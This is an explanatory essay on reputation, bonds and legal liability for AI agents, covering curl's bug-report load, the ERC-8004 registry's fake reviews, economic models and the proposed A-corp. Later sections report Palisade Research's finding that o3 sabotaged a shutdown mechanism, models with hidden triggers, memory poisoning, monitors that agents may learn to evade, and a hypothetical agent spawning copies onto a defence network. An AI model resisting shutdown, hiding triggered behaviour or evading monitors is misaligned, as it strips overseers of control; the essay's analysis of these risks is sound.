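A refundable fee for each report would act as a bond, putting the cost on people who send bad ones. Stenberg considered this in 2025. He thought it would probably reduce the number of bad reports, but that it was a hostile demand for an open project to make, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to handle the money. Ending the rewards was simpler, but it also took income away from skilled researchers.

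matplotlib's rule that a human must review AI-written code gives some of the work back to the submitter. It helps only if the human really checks the code, which the maintainers can't see. The contributor on Modular's forum made a related objection, that even a careful human may not know what the project wants, and he suggested settling that earlier, before anyone writes the code.

Projects can also automate some of the review. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports a finding by He and colleagues that automated review had already overtaken human review in projects that adopted coding agents. In the earlier calculation, maintainers received 23 bad submissions for every good one and spent 12 hours reviewing all 24. A filter that stopped 90 per cent of the bad submissions and none of the good ones would cut that to about 1.7 hours. But someone has to pay for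 the computing, and filtering out junk would have done little for curl by 2026, because its maintainers were struggling with real bugs. Stenberg says that AI tools are still poor at judging whether a bug is a vulnerability and how serious it is.

Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly. Stenberg says over 90 per cent of reports in recent years fell below high severity. He hopes outsiders will help assess reports and write fixes, which would spread the work over more people without reducing it. Curl's users bear the risk, because attackers can now read about these flaws before the release that fixes them. He calls this unfortunate but unavoidable.

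The July pause also put users at risk, and when it ended Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had taken advantage of it. Companies that depend on curl could have reduced their risk by buying a support contract, since he had promised to keep helping paying customers during the pause, but no new customers signed up.

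## ERC-8004: a public reputation registry for agents

Vouch relies on people who already know one another, but an agent that wants to hire another agent online may know nothing about the candidates or their owners. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a public record to help such strangers decide whom to trust. It runs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and anyone can read). Anyone can register an agent, and no company controls the record.

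An owner could register one name and let it collect the reviews of every short-lived instance that works under it.

### What the registries record

The proposal has three parts:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing the agent's services and how to reach them.
- The Reputation Registry stores feedback as a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime". Reviewers can link to a file with details, including proof of payment.
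- The Validation Registry is for independent checks, for example by someone who runs the same job again and compares the results.

The registries do not require the owner's legal identity. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that an agent's signature doesn't include its language model either, even though a different model can behave very differently.

An agent's number is a token that its owner can sell, and the buyer also gets the reviews that somebody else earned, much as in Tadelis's model of traded names. The ledger records the sale, but clients have to check for it.

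In the original proposal, an agent that accepted a task would authorise the client to review it. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The software that went live on 29 January 2026 has neither restriction, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026). Any account can review an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators.

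This change has advantages and drawbacks for a commons. Under the original rule, a maintainer whose time an agent had wasted could not have complained, because the maintainer had never been the agent's client. The live rule allows that complaint, but it also allows one from a competitor who has never dealt with the agent.

The later draft describes feedback as a public good. An honest reviewer spends time and perhaps pays a transaction fee, while the benefit goes mostly to other people. The draft also warns that one party can pose as many reviewers. It predicts that specialised services will work out which reviewers to trust, but those services would have to supply the trusted starting point.

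### Paying for a single job

ERC-8004 leaves payments to other systems, such as x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025. With x402, a program requests something from a server, such as data, and the server replies with a price. The program then repeats its request with a signed payment attached. A third party, called a facilitator, checks the payment and carries it out on the blockchain.

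Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, proposed holding an agent's payment until its work is done. The client deposits the payment, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator named at the start decides whether to release the money or refund it. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund.

Like the contracts in CoopEval, this arrangement works within a single encounter, because the agent gets paid only if the evaluator accepts its work. But the evaluator may be the client, who could reject the work and still keep it. A participant in a forum discussion of *ERC-8183* described a scheme in which evaluators post bonds and are assigned to jobs partly at random, so that clients can't choose a friendly one. Somebody would still have to decide when an evaluator had judged badly enough to lose its bond.

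### Registrations and reviews in early 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on Ethereum and two compatible networks, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. They found no working Validation Registry on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
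| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviews with no stated evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Of the 173,473 registered agents, only about 12,000 offered a service a client could try to use. Many of the others were reserved numbers with no description. Some came from platforms that register agents in bulk and pass them to customers, which is legitimate but makes the total a poor measure of use. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations but little activity.

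Most reviewers had probably never paid an agent. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of them had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 uses. Even that figure may include some who never paid an agent, because other services use the same kind of transfer.

To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced the money that first funded each account and flagged accounts that shared a source. This could wrongly flag unrelated people who bought their first coins from the same exchange. However, the largest groups also gave long lists of agents similar scores and the same labels, which looks more like automation than the opinions of separate customers.

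Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The researchers did not establish whether anyone lost money by trusting these scores.

### Changing a score for less than a cent

Reviewers paid about 5.5 cents per review on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base. Suppose an agent has four ratings that average 85, and clients want at least 90. Two new ratings of 100 would raise the average to 90 and cost about half a cent in total on Base. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed only one top rating to reach that threshold.

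The live software doesn't limit scores to 100, so a single review can change an agent's average even more. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with an average score of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would lower that average to zero. Some large numbers were legitimate, because the registry also lets reviewers report figures such as revenue. But averaging those figures with ratings out of 100 is meaningless.

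Base's agents had little business to lose. Among those whose payments the researchers could identify, the median agent had received 70 cents in total, though that was still 259 times the price of the review that could change its standing. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a buyer that spends according to such a reputation score has no built-in limit on its losses.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median score rather than the average, limiting each reviewer's influence, making influence more expensive when more money depends on the score, and requiring evidence of a payment or completed task. But an owner can pay itself from a second account and offer the transfer as proof, which weakens the evidence requirement. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns that x402 payments are almost free to fake, since the facilitator covers the transaction fee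 and nothing on the blockchain shows who controls an account.

A fee that the owner does not get back would make faking business more expensive. If a marketplace keeps 2 per cent of every payment, faking $100 of business costs the owner $2. But honest agents would pay the same rate on every real job.

### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

Even if every review were genuine, a good record would tempt an agent to steal, because clients entrust more money to agents that have one. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli model how an agent weighs its future income against what it could steal today.

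In their model, an agent's reputation has a level, which reflects how good its ratings are, and a depth, which reflects how much evidence supports them. These determine v, the value of the business that clients entrust to the agent in each period. The agent can serve honestly and earn a fee f per unit of business, or it can steal a share θ of what clients entrusted to it and then start again at a cost κ. Improving its reputation raises v, which increases both the fees it can expect and the amount it can steal.

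Now suppose the agent has to post a bond equal to a share s of its business, and loses the bond if it cheats. Tying up each unit of bond costs it a per period, for example in lost interest. Looking only at the current period, it earns

fv − asv by serving honestly, and

θv − sv − κ by cheating.

Honesty is at least as profitable when the first amount is no smaller than the second, which gives

s ≥ (θ − f − κ/v)/(1 − a).

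For example, let θ = 0.5, f = 0.05, κ = 10, v = 100 and a = 0.02. The bond must be at least (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.1)/0.98, or about 36 per cent of the business handled. At that level, an honest agent earns a fee of 5 and loses 0.7 by tying up the bond, which leaves 4.3. An agent that cheats gains 50 but loses its bond of 35.7 and pays 10 to start again, which also leaves 4.3.

Agents with more business need larger bonds even as a percentage, because the cost of starting again is fixed:

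| Business per period (v) | Smallest sufficient bond |
|---|---|
| 20 | None |
| 50 | 26% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 45% |

A marketplace that requires the same percentage from everyone therefore has to set it for the busiest agent, which is why Gatta and colleagues use the maximum value of v.

An owner who plans to cheat once and leave for good never has to start again, so κ = 0 and the bond in the example rises to about 46 per cent.

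In this model, a bond large enough to deter theft still gives an agent no reason to work carefully. Careful work benefits the agent only by improving its reputation for later periods, so an agent in its last period does best by making no effort.

### Counting the business still to come

The one-period formula leaves out the future fees that an agent loses by ruining its reputation. Gatta and colleagues include these by giving each period's income β times the weight of the previous period's, so β works like δ in the public goods game.

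A simple version shows how much this changes the result. Suppose reputations change so slowly that an honest agent's business stays the same, and that an agent with a new name gets no business at all. Honest service is then worth (f − as)v/(1 − β) in total, while cheating is worth the same as before. With the other figures unchanged and v = 100, the smallest sufficient bond is:

| Weight on the next period (β) | Expected further periods | Smallest sufficient bond |
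|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 9 | None |

An owner that expects nine more periods of business under the same name therefore doesn't need a bond to stay honest, even if it starts a new instance for every job.

If a new name can attract some business, cheating becomes more tempting. For example, if a new name brings in 20 units per period, the bond has to rise from 17 to 21 per cent at β = 0.8.

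Without a bond, a better reputation can strengthen or weaken an agent's incentive to be honest. Each extra unit of business brings an honest agent f/(1 − β) in fees over time, while a dishonest one can take θ of it now. In the example, these are equal at β = 0.9. When β is higher, a better reputation gives an agent more reason to stay honest, but when β is lower, the agents that clients trust most have the most to gain by cheating them.

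Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer, letting reputations change with each period's work. Larger bonds and greater weight on the future generally reduced the range of reputations at which cheating paid. In one case where reputations changed slowly, a bond of at most 30 per cent eliminated that range, whereas the one-period formula gives 61 per cent. When they let reputations change faster, the simple version became less accurate.

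They also found, less intuitively, that agents had less reason to cheat when they had to start again under a new name afterwards than when they could carry on under the old one. A cheat that keeps its name gets a lower score but also keeps its long record. On a scale of 0 to 100, one rating of 0 would lower the average of the agent with 1,552 reviews only from 99.9 to 99.8. A registry that averages ratings could therefore let a cheat keep almost all its standing after one large theft. To prevent this, clients would have to disregard the rest of an agent's record once they had proof of theft.

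### What bonds cost honest agents

In the first example, an honest agent gives up about 14 per cent of its fee income to keep its bond in place. If a doubles to 0.04, the share rises to about 29 per cent. The agent also gains less by attracting business, because every extra unit requires more bond. Gatta and colleagues prove that honest agents put the same or less effort into quality when the bond is larger.

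They recommend the smallest bond that prevents cheating. A marketplace could also reduce the burden by paying interest on bonds, or by accepting assets the owner has little other use for.

A larger bond can make cheating more tempting by making honest work less profitable. This can happen when a is greater than 1 − β and the agent has a lot of business. In the simple version of the model, this never turns an honest agent into a cheat, provided that the fee is larger than the cost of tying up a unit of bond. The researchers leave to future work the case where the bond is so large that honest work loses money.

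ERC-8004 leaves whoever runs the checks to decide when an agent loses its bond. A client who has lost money has an obvious reason to ask for that penalty, but nobody has the same reason to report an agent that left a shared page out of date. For a bond to protect a commons, the marketplace would have to let outsiders make claims against the bond, and then deal with false claims.

### The argument that agents cannot have reputations

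Hu, Rong and Van Kleek reject the whole approach. They list eight conditions that reputation needs and argue that language model agents cannot meet them. The last column shows who or what could meet each condition if an owner runs short-lived agents under one registered name.

| Condition | Meaning | What could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | The rated party persists | The registered name and its owner |
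| Consistent behaviour | Past conduct predicts later conduct | A system that changes little between jobs |
| Repeated interaction | The same parties keep dealing with others | The owner, through many instances |
| Memory | The rated party and the community keep records | The owner and the registry |
| Observability | Others see what happened or get reliable reports | Genuine reviews |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad reputation hurts | The owner, through lost business |
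| Costly identity | New names are expensive | A bond or fee, which ERC-8004 does not require |
| Social learning | Others learn from the punishment | Other owners |

Hu and colleagues apply the conditions to the agent and find four features that make them hard to meet. An agent is made of parts, such as a model, instructions, tools and memory, and its owner can replace any of them. Its character is easy to change, and they cite research in which giving a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic. Its memory is separate from the model, so other people can alter it. In one study they cite, an attack planted false memories in 98 per cent of attempts. Finally, anyone who runs an agent can copy or replace it at almost no cost.

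These features make a registered name an unreliable guide to the system behind it. An owner can earn good reviews with a capable model and then switch to a cheaper one under the same name. Owners can also abandon a name with bad reviews, or copy a trusted agent's behaviour and sell the copy under another name. Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, where the same name may cover very different patterns of behaviour.

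### Choosing agents that fear nothing

An agent's record can help clients choose an agent even if the agent doesn't care about the record and behaves no differently because of it. Suppose half of all agents do a job correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the other half do so 50 per cent of the time. A client who picks an agent at random gets a correct result 70 per cent of the time, but this rises to 88 per cent if the client picks only among agents that succeeded in all of their last five jobs.

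In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, agents became more accurate when they were fined for mistakes. The fines changed which instructions survived, although none of the agents could have feared a penalty.

Replacing the system behind a name makes this kind of selection less reliable. If one in five of the agents with perfect records now runs a new system drawn at random, the client's success rate falls from 88 to 84 per cent. If every owner waits for five good reviews and then switches to the worse system, it falls to 50 per cent, which is worse than choosing at random. Selection can therefore cope with occasional, unplanned changes, but a client also needs some way to penalise owners who switch on purpose.

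Hu and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish relying on an agent's past performance from trusting its inner commitments, and say such reliance is degraded but still possible. They also acknowledge that RepuNet, a reputation system for language model agents, succeeded in an experiment where identities and configurations stayed fixed and nobody tried to manipulate the scores. RepuNet's agents had no bodies in which to feel punishment, so the experiment suggests that stable identities and configurations matter more than whether an agent feels its punishment.

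Hu and colleagues also weaken their case when they answer the objection that companies have reputations without having bodies. They reply that people such as shareholders and employees bear a company's losses, but an agent's owner can bear losses in the same way. However, they expect that more agents will have no identifiable owner, and the point about owners doesn't apply to those agents.

Two of their conditions are also stricter than the theory requires. They say the same parties must interact repeatedly, but Nowak and Sigmund's model sustains cooperation without repeated encounters. They also say Friedman and Resnick prove that cooperation collapses when names are free, but the theorem shows only a limited loss of cooperation, as long as newcomers accept poor treatment at first. That arrangement stops working at high turnover, so the claim of collapse comes closer to being true when most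 agents arrive under new names.

The results from ERC-8004 support Hu and colleagues' warning that agents' scores can give false confidence. But anonymous reviews that cost 0.27 cents each and require no proof of purchase would be unreliable for human plumbers too. The first year's failures are therefore better evidence about those rules than about whether an agent can have a useful reputation.

### Tying the record to one exact system

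Hu and colleagues propose to control what agents do instead of rating them afterwards. They would first tie each identity cryptographically to one configuration of model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the reputation, so a client could be sure that the reviews described the system it was hiring. To protect trade secrets, the owner could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

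They acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a change should reset an agent's record. If saving one new fact to memory resets it, an agent that learns from every job will never have more than one review. If changes to memory don't reset it, an attacker can plant false memories that change the agent's behaviour while its record stays the same.

Resetting the record after every change would also give owners the wrong incentives. An owner with excellent reviews might leave a security flaw unfixed to keep them, while an owner with terrible reviews could clear them by changing one word of the instructions. The new evaluation would then have to catch what the old reviews had shown, and if evaluations were that good, clients would have little need for reviews.

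A registry could avoid this by keeping two records, one for the owner and one for the configuration. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends a similar identity that includes the operator, the model version, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. A client could then see that the current version is new but its owner has a long history of honest work. An owner could not erase its history by editing a prompt, but it could still do so by registering under another name, unless somebody checks its identity.

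An agent's behaviour can change even when its configuration does not. The same model can respond differently to different requests, and Hu and colleagues cite models that behaved well in tests but stopped doing so when they met a particular trigger. They therefore also want software that compares an agent's actions with its declared specification as it works, and restricts or stops the agent if the two differ. This would suit short-lived agents better than reviews do, because the software can act before the session ends.

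Monitoring has unsolved problems as well. Hu and colleagues expect an arms race between software that recognises suspicious behaviour and agents that learn to disguise it. Someone must also be able to stop the agent, and a public registry cannot stop a program running on its owner's computer. The software can enforce only what the specification covers. An agent that promises to report genuine bugs could keep that promise and still send curl's maintainers more reports than they have time to read.

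## Owners who outlast their agents: identifiers and liability

Many firms treat their customers well for decades, even as employees retire and managers change jobs. Economists have offered two explanations. One is that employees' time at the firm overlaps, so each has colleagues who can reward or punish them. The other is that the firm's name carries a reputation, which its current owner can sell.

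### Members who overlap

Cremer (1986) argued in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* that people who stay for a limited time cooperate more if the organisation will outlast them. Dickson and Shepsle's *Working and Shirking* applies this idea to public goods. In their model, a new generation joins the group each period while the oldest leaves, and everyone knows who is about to go.

Suppose each player in CoopEval's three-player game stays for exactly three rounds, and one leaves after every round. A player in its last round can't be punished afterward, so it will keep its unit. A rule that everyone must always contribute therefore fails. But the group can ask players to contribute in their first two rounds and let them keep their unit in the third. If anyone breaks this rule, nobody contributes again.

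| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player follows the rule | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Player stops contributing in round 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Player never contributes | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |

A player does best by following the rule, because a player that breaks it loses its free ride in the last round. Each player gets less than the 4.5 it would get if everyone always contributed, but more than the 3 it would get if nobody did. Cremer similarly found that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. A group could also excuse newcomers for a while, but Dickson and Shepsle prove that there is always a rule without this grace period that would give members more over their whole stay.

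Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, showed that groups can come close to any outcome that benefits everyone if their members live and overlap for long enough. People may not manage this in practice. In *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), most participants failed to use the overlap to cooperate. Even when the experimenters recommended grim trigger, most chose safe strategies that ignored what others had done.

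Overlap has no effect on an agent that stays for only one period, because its first period is also its last. The length of a period depends on how quickly others can respond. Agents on the July message board often answered one another within minutes, so one run could contain many periods. But a maintainer who reviews a change three days later cannot reward or punish the session that wrote it.

### A name with a resale value

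Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, offered a solution that works even if each owner stays for only one period. A customer decides whether to trust a seller, who then either deals honestly or cheats. Suppose an honest sale gives each of them 1, while cheating gives the seller 2 and the customer −1. If the customer doesn't trust the seller, both get 0. A seller with one period in business and nothing to lose would cheat, so no customer would trust it.

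Now suppose the seller has to buy the firm's name at a price p, and can sell it to the next owner at the same price. Customers trust the name only if nobody has ever cheated under it, so cheating makes it worthless. Over the period, the seller earns

1 − p + p = 1 by being honest, and

2 − p by cheating.

If the price p is above 1, a seller earns more by being honest. At a price of 3, for example, an honest seller ends up with 1 and a dishonest one with −1. The seller will never meet another customer, but it behaves well because the next owner will pay only for a clean name.

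The seller gets its money back later than it paid, so suppose it values the resale price at only β times as much. It now stays honest only if βp is at least 1, so the price must be at least 1/β. But nobody will buy the name if the loss from waiting to resell it exceeds the profit, so p can be at most 1/(1−β). At β = 0.8, any price from 1.25 to 5 satisfies both conditions. Such a price exists whenever β is at least 0.5, which is also the lowest β at which a seller who stayed in business forever would remain honest. In this model, the market for names can therefore keep short-lived sellers honest whenever an unlimited life would.

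The arrangement is fragile because the name is valuable only as long as people expect it to be. If customers decide to trust nobody, the name becomes worthless even if no owner has cheated. A known end date would also make the name worthless. The last owner could not resell it and would cheat, so customers would not trust that owner and nobody would buy the name from the owner before. That owner would then cheat too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier owner.

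### Who buys good names

In Kreps's model, all sellers are alike. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, allowed some to be better than others and assumed that customers do not notice when a name changes hands. Sellers then always trade names, but some bad sellers buy good names. In Tadelis (2001), *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, prices also rise after a success and fall after a failure.

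In a later paper, *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, Tadelis argues that owners near the end of their careers work as hard as young owners because they want to sell a good name. But if customers can see when names are sold, the market for names can collapse and some of these incentives disappear. A public registry like ERC-8004 records every sale, which helps clients avoid a name bought to be exploited but may also make honest owners less willing to invest in one.

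Other economists doubt that selling names helps. Filipovich (2000) studied several model economies in which buyers have imperfect information, and found that trade in names did not improve outcomes and could worsen them. Marvel and Ye (2008) found that when owners can sell trademarks, they receive more of the reward for good work when they sell and less while they are working. If people prefer money sooner, everyone ends up worse off.

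### The instance decides and the owner gains

A name can keep short-lived owners honest only if customers and later owners can see what happened under it, and if whoever decides how to behave gains from the name's value. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, emphasises that in Kreps's theory the firm matters only if its successive short-lived heads have an interest in its reputation.

An AI instance makes many of the decisions but does not own the business's name. It won't receive the resale price, and once somebody deletes it, it has nothing left to lose. The owner gains from the name and can influence the instance by choosing its model, instructions and permissions. An owner that plans to close next month still has a reason to keep its agents honest if it can sell the business with its reputation.

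The model's developer also has a reputation to protect. If the model runs in a million sessions a day, one neglected page will hardly affect that reputation, but a habit of neglecting pages would show up across many projects. The developer could remove the habit for all of them through training. Developers therefore have more reason than an owner of ten agents to correct habits, and less reason to worry about a single incident.

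People also have to agree on what counts as bad conduct. Itoh explains that Kreps saw corporate culture as a set of principles for situations that nobody foresaw when writing the contract. Such principles let others judge whether a firm acted fairly. An owner could announce that its agents report any fault they notice in a shared project. If an agent then ignored a fault, others would know that the owner had broken a promise, even if the agent's task never mentioned the fault.

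### Linking an agent to somebody who can answer for it

A name disciplines an owner only if others can connect the agent's actions to it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose three tools for this:

- Identity binding checks the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions.
- Certification lets somebody make, verify and withdraw claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use.
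- An agent ID identifies a particular instance and holds information about it, including its certificates.

Identity binding has been compared to car registration, where a register links a number plate to the responsible driver. An agent can be linked to more than one party. If an employee's agent causes harm, the employee, a manager who reviewed its work and the company might each bear some responsibility.

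Agent IDs suit short-lived agents because each instance gets its own, much as an operating system gives each running program a number. The ID can show which session damaged a file, but once the instance is deleted, only identity binding links that ID to someone who can pay for the repair.

Chan and colleagues point out that existing systems already do some of this. Banks must verify their customers, and many websites require users to log in. But a login may reveal only a pseudonym, and when they wrote, agents had no comparable way to identify themselves to one another. Adding the owner's identity to an agent's messages is also unreliable, because someone can remove it.

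Agent IDs also help only if other people's systems recognise them, but other tools work even if nobody else adopts them. For example, a company that can reverse its agents' actions can repair some mistakes immediately. For a project with stretched maintainers, an easy way to undo all of one agent's changes may be more useful at first than knowing who owns the agent.

### Permission to act for someone else

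Identity alone does not show what an owner has allowed an agent to do. Authenticated delegation gives the agent a credential that lets others check who authorised it and for what. An owner might let one instance read a project's files, another propose changes, and a third spend up to $100. If one misbehaves, the owner can cancel its credential without affecting the others.

The technical standards for this are older than today's agents. In 2012, the Internet Engineering Task Force published the OAuth 2.0 standard, which lets a program act for a user with a token that limits what the program may do. In 2013, it added a standard way to cancel these tokens. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a standard for digital signatures. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that these tools are mature enough to manage agents.

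A valid credential, like a registered name, is weak evidence of how the agent will behave, because the owner can change the model behind it. Hu and colleagues give the example of Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents find and contact one another. Each agent's operator writes its description, and the protocol deliberately hides how the agent works. Delegation still limits the damage from a bad change, because an agent with permission only to read cannot delete anything, whichever model it runs on.

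### What the law already requires

Existing legal duties mostly fall on companies and people, and only some help trace an agent. US banks must identify their customers, so an agent with access to a bank account usually leaves a trail. California forbids some kinds of deception by bots. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Arbel and colleagues note that the act does not specify how to attribute such an evasion when one model runs as millions of instances.

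Company law can make owners harder to find. Delaware and Wyoming let people form a limited liability company without naming its owners in the founding document. Federal rules were meant to fill this gap by requiring companies to report their owners, but they now exempt companies created in the United States. An agent's credential could therefore identify a company without revealing who owns it.

Lawmakers also disagree about whether an agent could be responsible for itself. According to soniafpearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, several US states have introduced bills to bar AI from legal personhood. In 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them.

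### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Its founders would have to disclose its owners, and any change of owner would take effect only once the change was in a public record.

They illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult agents from several other companies, and together they connect the home to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can find out which one chose the connection or whom it was working for.

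If the assistant had worked for an A-corp, it would have held a master key and given each copy a token with limited powers. Investigators could follow a signature from the token to the key, and from there to the A-corp and its owner, without having to decide whether 17 copies were one agent or 17. The A-corp would be legally responsible for any act that carried its signature, even if a copy had disobeyed.

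An agent signs when the other party requires it. A bank can refuse an unsigned payment, but an agent can probe somebody's router or overload a public website without showing a credential. Signatures are therefore better for tracing deals than for tracing harm to strangers. Arbel and colleagues expect that governments may eventually need to require people to use A-corps for capable agents. A shared project could act sooner by accepting changes only from agents with a credential, though agents without one could still use what it publishes.

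### Why suing the owner may not be enough

A victim can already sue an agent's owner in some cases, if the victim can find the owner. An A-corp would make the owner easier to find and would have its own assets that the victim could claim. Arbel and colleagues think these assets could deter the AI agents as well as the humans.

Their argument starts from the limits of owner liability. An owner may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a careful owner can't predict or watch everything an agent does, because delegating decisions is the point of having one. They compare the owner to the employer of a shop worker who commits murder. The law may hold the employer liable for careless hiring, but it also punishes the worker, who was in the best position to prevent the crime.

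The agents running an A-corp need money and computing power to achieve their goals. If a court can take some of the A-corp's money, those agents have a reason to avoid causing harm even if they care nothing for the law. They also have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since others might waste the A-corp's assets. A-corps whose agents share control with the wrong agents should eventually run out of money, so the ones that remain should be those whose agents act together.

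This works less well for agents that stop after one task. If an instance's only goal is to fix a bug within the hour, a court fining the A-corp three months later does not hinder that goal. The fine would matter to a manager that expected to use the money, such as a lasting agent or a succession of instances with the same memory and goals. Like Kreps's seller, the decision-maker needs an interest in the organisation's future value.

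An instance might also care about the A-corp's future if it treats other instances' success as its own. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that had already resisted shutdown did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models may be concerned about their copies. But resistance also depended heavily on wording, so an owner could not safely rely on that concern.

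### When an A-corp cannot pay

Arbel and colleagues would normally limit an owner's losses to what they had invested in the A-corp. They argue that this would encourage people to use A-corps, and that punishing owners for harm they could not have prevented deters nothing. Courts could still reach an owner's other property in cases of fraud or if the A-corp had too little money to cover its risks. Owners would also remain liable for their own negligence or for ordering something unlawful.

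If an A-corp holds too little money, its owner may have no reason to be careful. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of causing $50,000 of damage, and a $300 safety check would prevent it. The check avoids $5,000 of damage on average, so it is worth buying. But if the A-corp holds only $1,000, the owner's expected loss is $100, and skipping the check is cheaper. The A-corp would need at least $3,000 at risk for the check to pay for itself. soniafpearson calls this the "judgment-proof problem", a term from the legal economist Steven Shavell.

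An owner could also close an A-corp after a scandal and open another, which is whitewashing with a company instead of a username. Registration fees and the money each A-corp must hold would make this more expensive. Public ownership records would help more, because customers could see that the same person owned both.

Hu and colleagues call the proposal a constructive complement to their own. They accept that it might create a stable party for the law to deal with, but say it does so by rearranging liability, without giving the agent a reputation to lose. That may be enough to protect a commons, because someone with money at stake can restrict a careless agent whether or not the agent cares about its reputation.

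### Owners who lack control, and agents without owners

The main objection to relying on owners is that they may gradually drop out. Hu and colleagues describe three levels:

| Level | Who stands behind the agent | What happens to a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An operator others can identify | It reaches someone who can act on it |
| 2 | A human with little understanding or control | It falls on someone who could not have prevented the harm |
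| 3 | Nobody | It reaches no one |

At level 2, they say, the human becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. This is a good argument against treating every harm as the owner's personal fault, but a weaker one against making owners pay. An owner who can't control each step can still decide how many agents to run, what they may access and whether to use them at all. If owners had to pay for damage, they would have a reason to make those choices carefully. But small owners might give up useful agents because they couldn't afford a rare but very large claim.

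Level 3 includes agents that other agents started, agents whose owners abandoned them while they were still running, and agents that support themselves. Hu and colleagues say the web is moving towards levels 2 and 3. They cite blockchain agents that control their own money and create new agents. These agents show that level 3 is possible, but Hu and colleagues do not count how many exist. soniafpearson writes that thousands of people have set bots free, but gives no source for the number.

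The cases in earlier sections suggest that agents with hidden owners are a more common problem than agents with no owner. GitHub lists the human who assigned a task as a co-author of Copilot's changes. OpenAI ran the agents in the July attack, and soniafpearson notes that Hugging Face would have a clear target if it wanted to sue. The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer had an owner, who came forward anonymously and could shut it down. ERC-8004's registrations can't show how many agents have no owner, because owners don't have to identify themselves.

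An agent without an owner also has to pay for computing. If its creator abandons it, it will normally stop when its account runs out of money or the provider closes the account. To last longer, it needs an income, free computing or somebody else's money. The payments that researchers found among ERC-8004 agents on Base were tiny, which suggests that few of those agents could support themselves for long, though this is weak evidence about agents outside the registry.

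These cases come from places where researchers could look, so agents that nobody can trace are less likely to appear among them. Such agents could become more common as computing gets cheaper and agents earn more. Missing owners are a reason to prepare other safeguards, but not yet a good reason to give up on owner liability for agents that have owners.

### Making ownerless agents easier to refuse

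An A-corp needs a human owner, so it cannot help with agents that have none. soniafpearson considers whether such agents could register and hold their own money, which a court could take. This would work only if the agent had a lasting identity, valued money and could not put its assets beyond the court's reach.

The essay proposes starting with computing power, because every agent needs it. Computing providers would serve only registered agents. Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, compares unregistered agents, which any provider could turn away, to ships without a nationality. Another option is to make anyone who deals with an unregistered agent liable for what it does.

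Neither would stop an agent with stolen credentials, private hardware or a provider willing to ignore the rules. soniafpearson acknowledges that registration would mainly catch agents that were already mostly law-abiding. An agent could also pay a person to open an account for it. If registration required a deposit, an agent without a backer would have to earn that money before it could enter the system.

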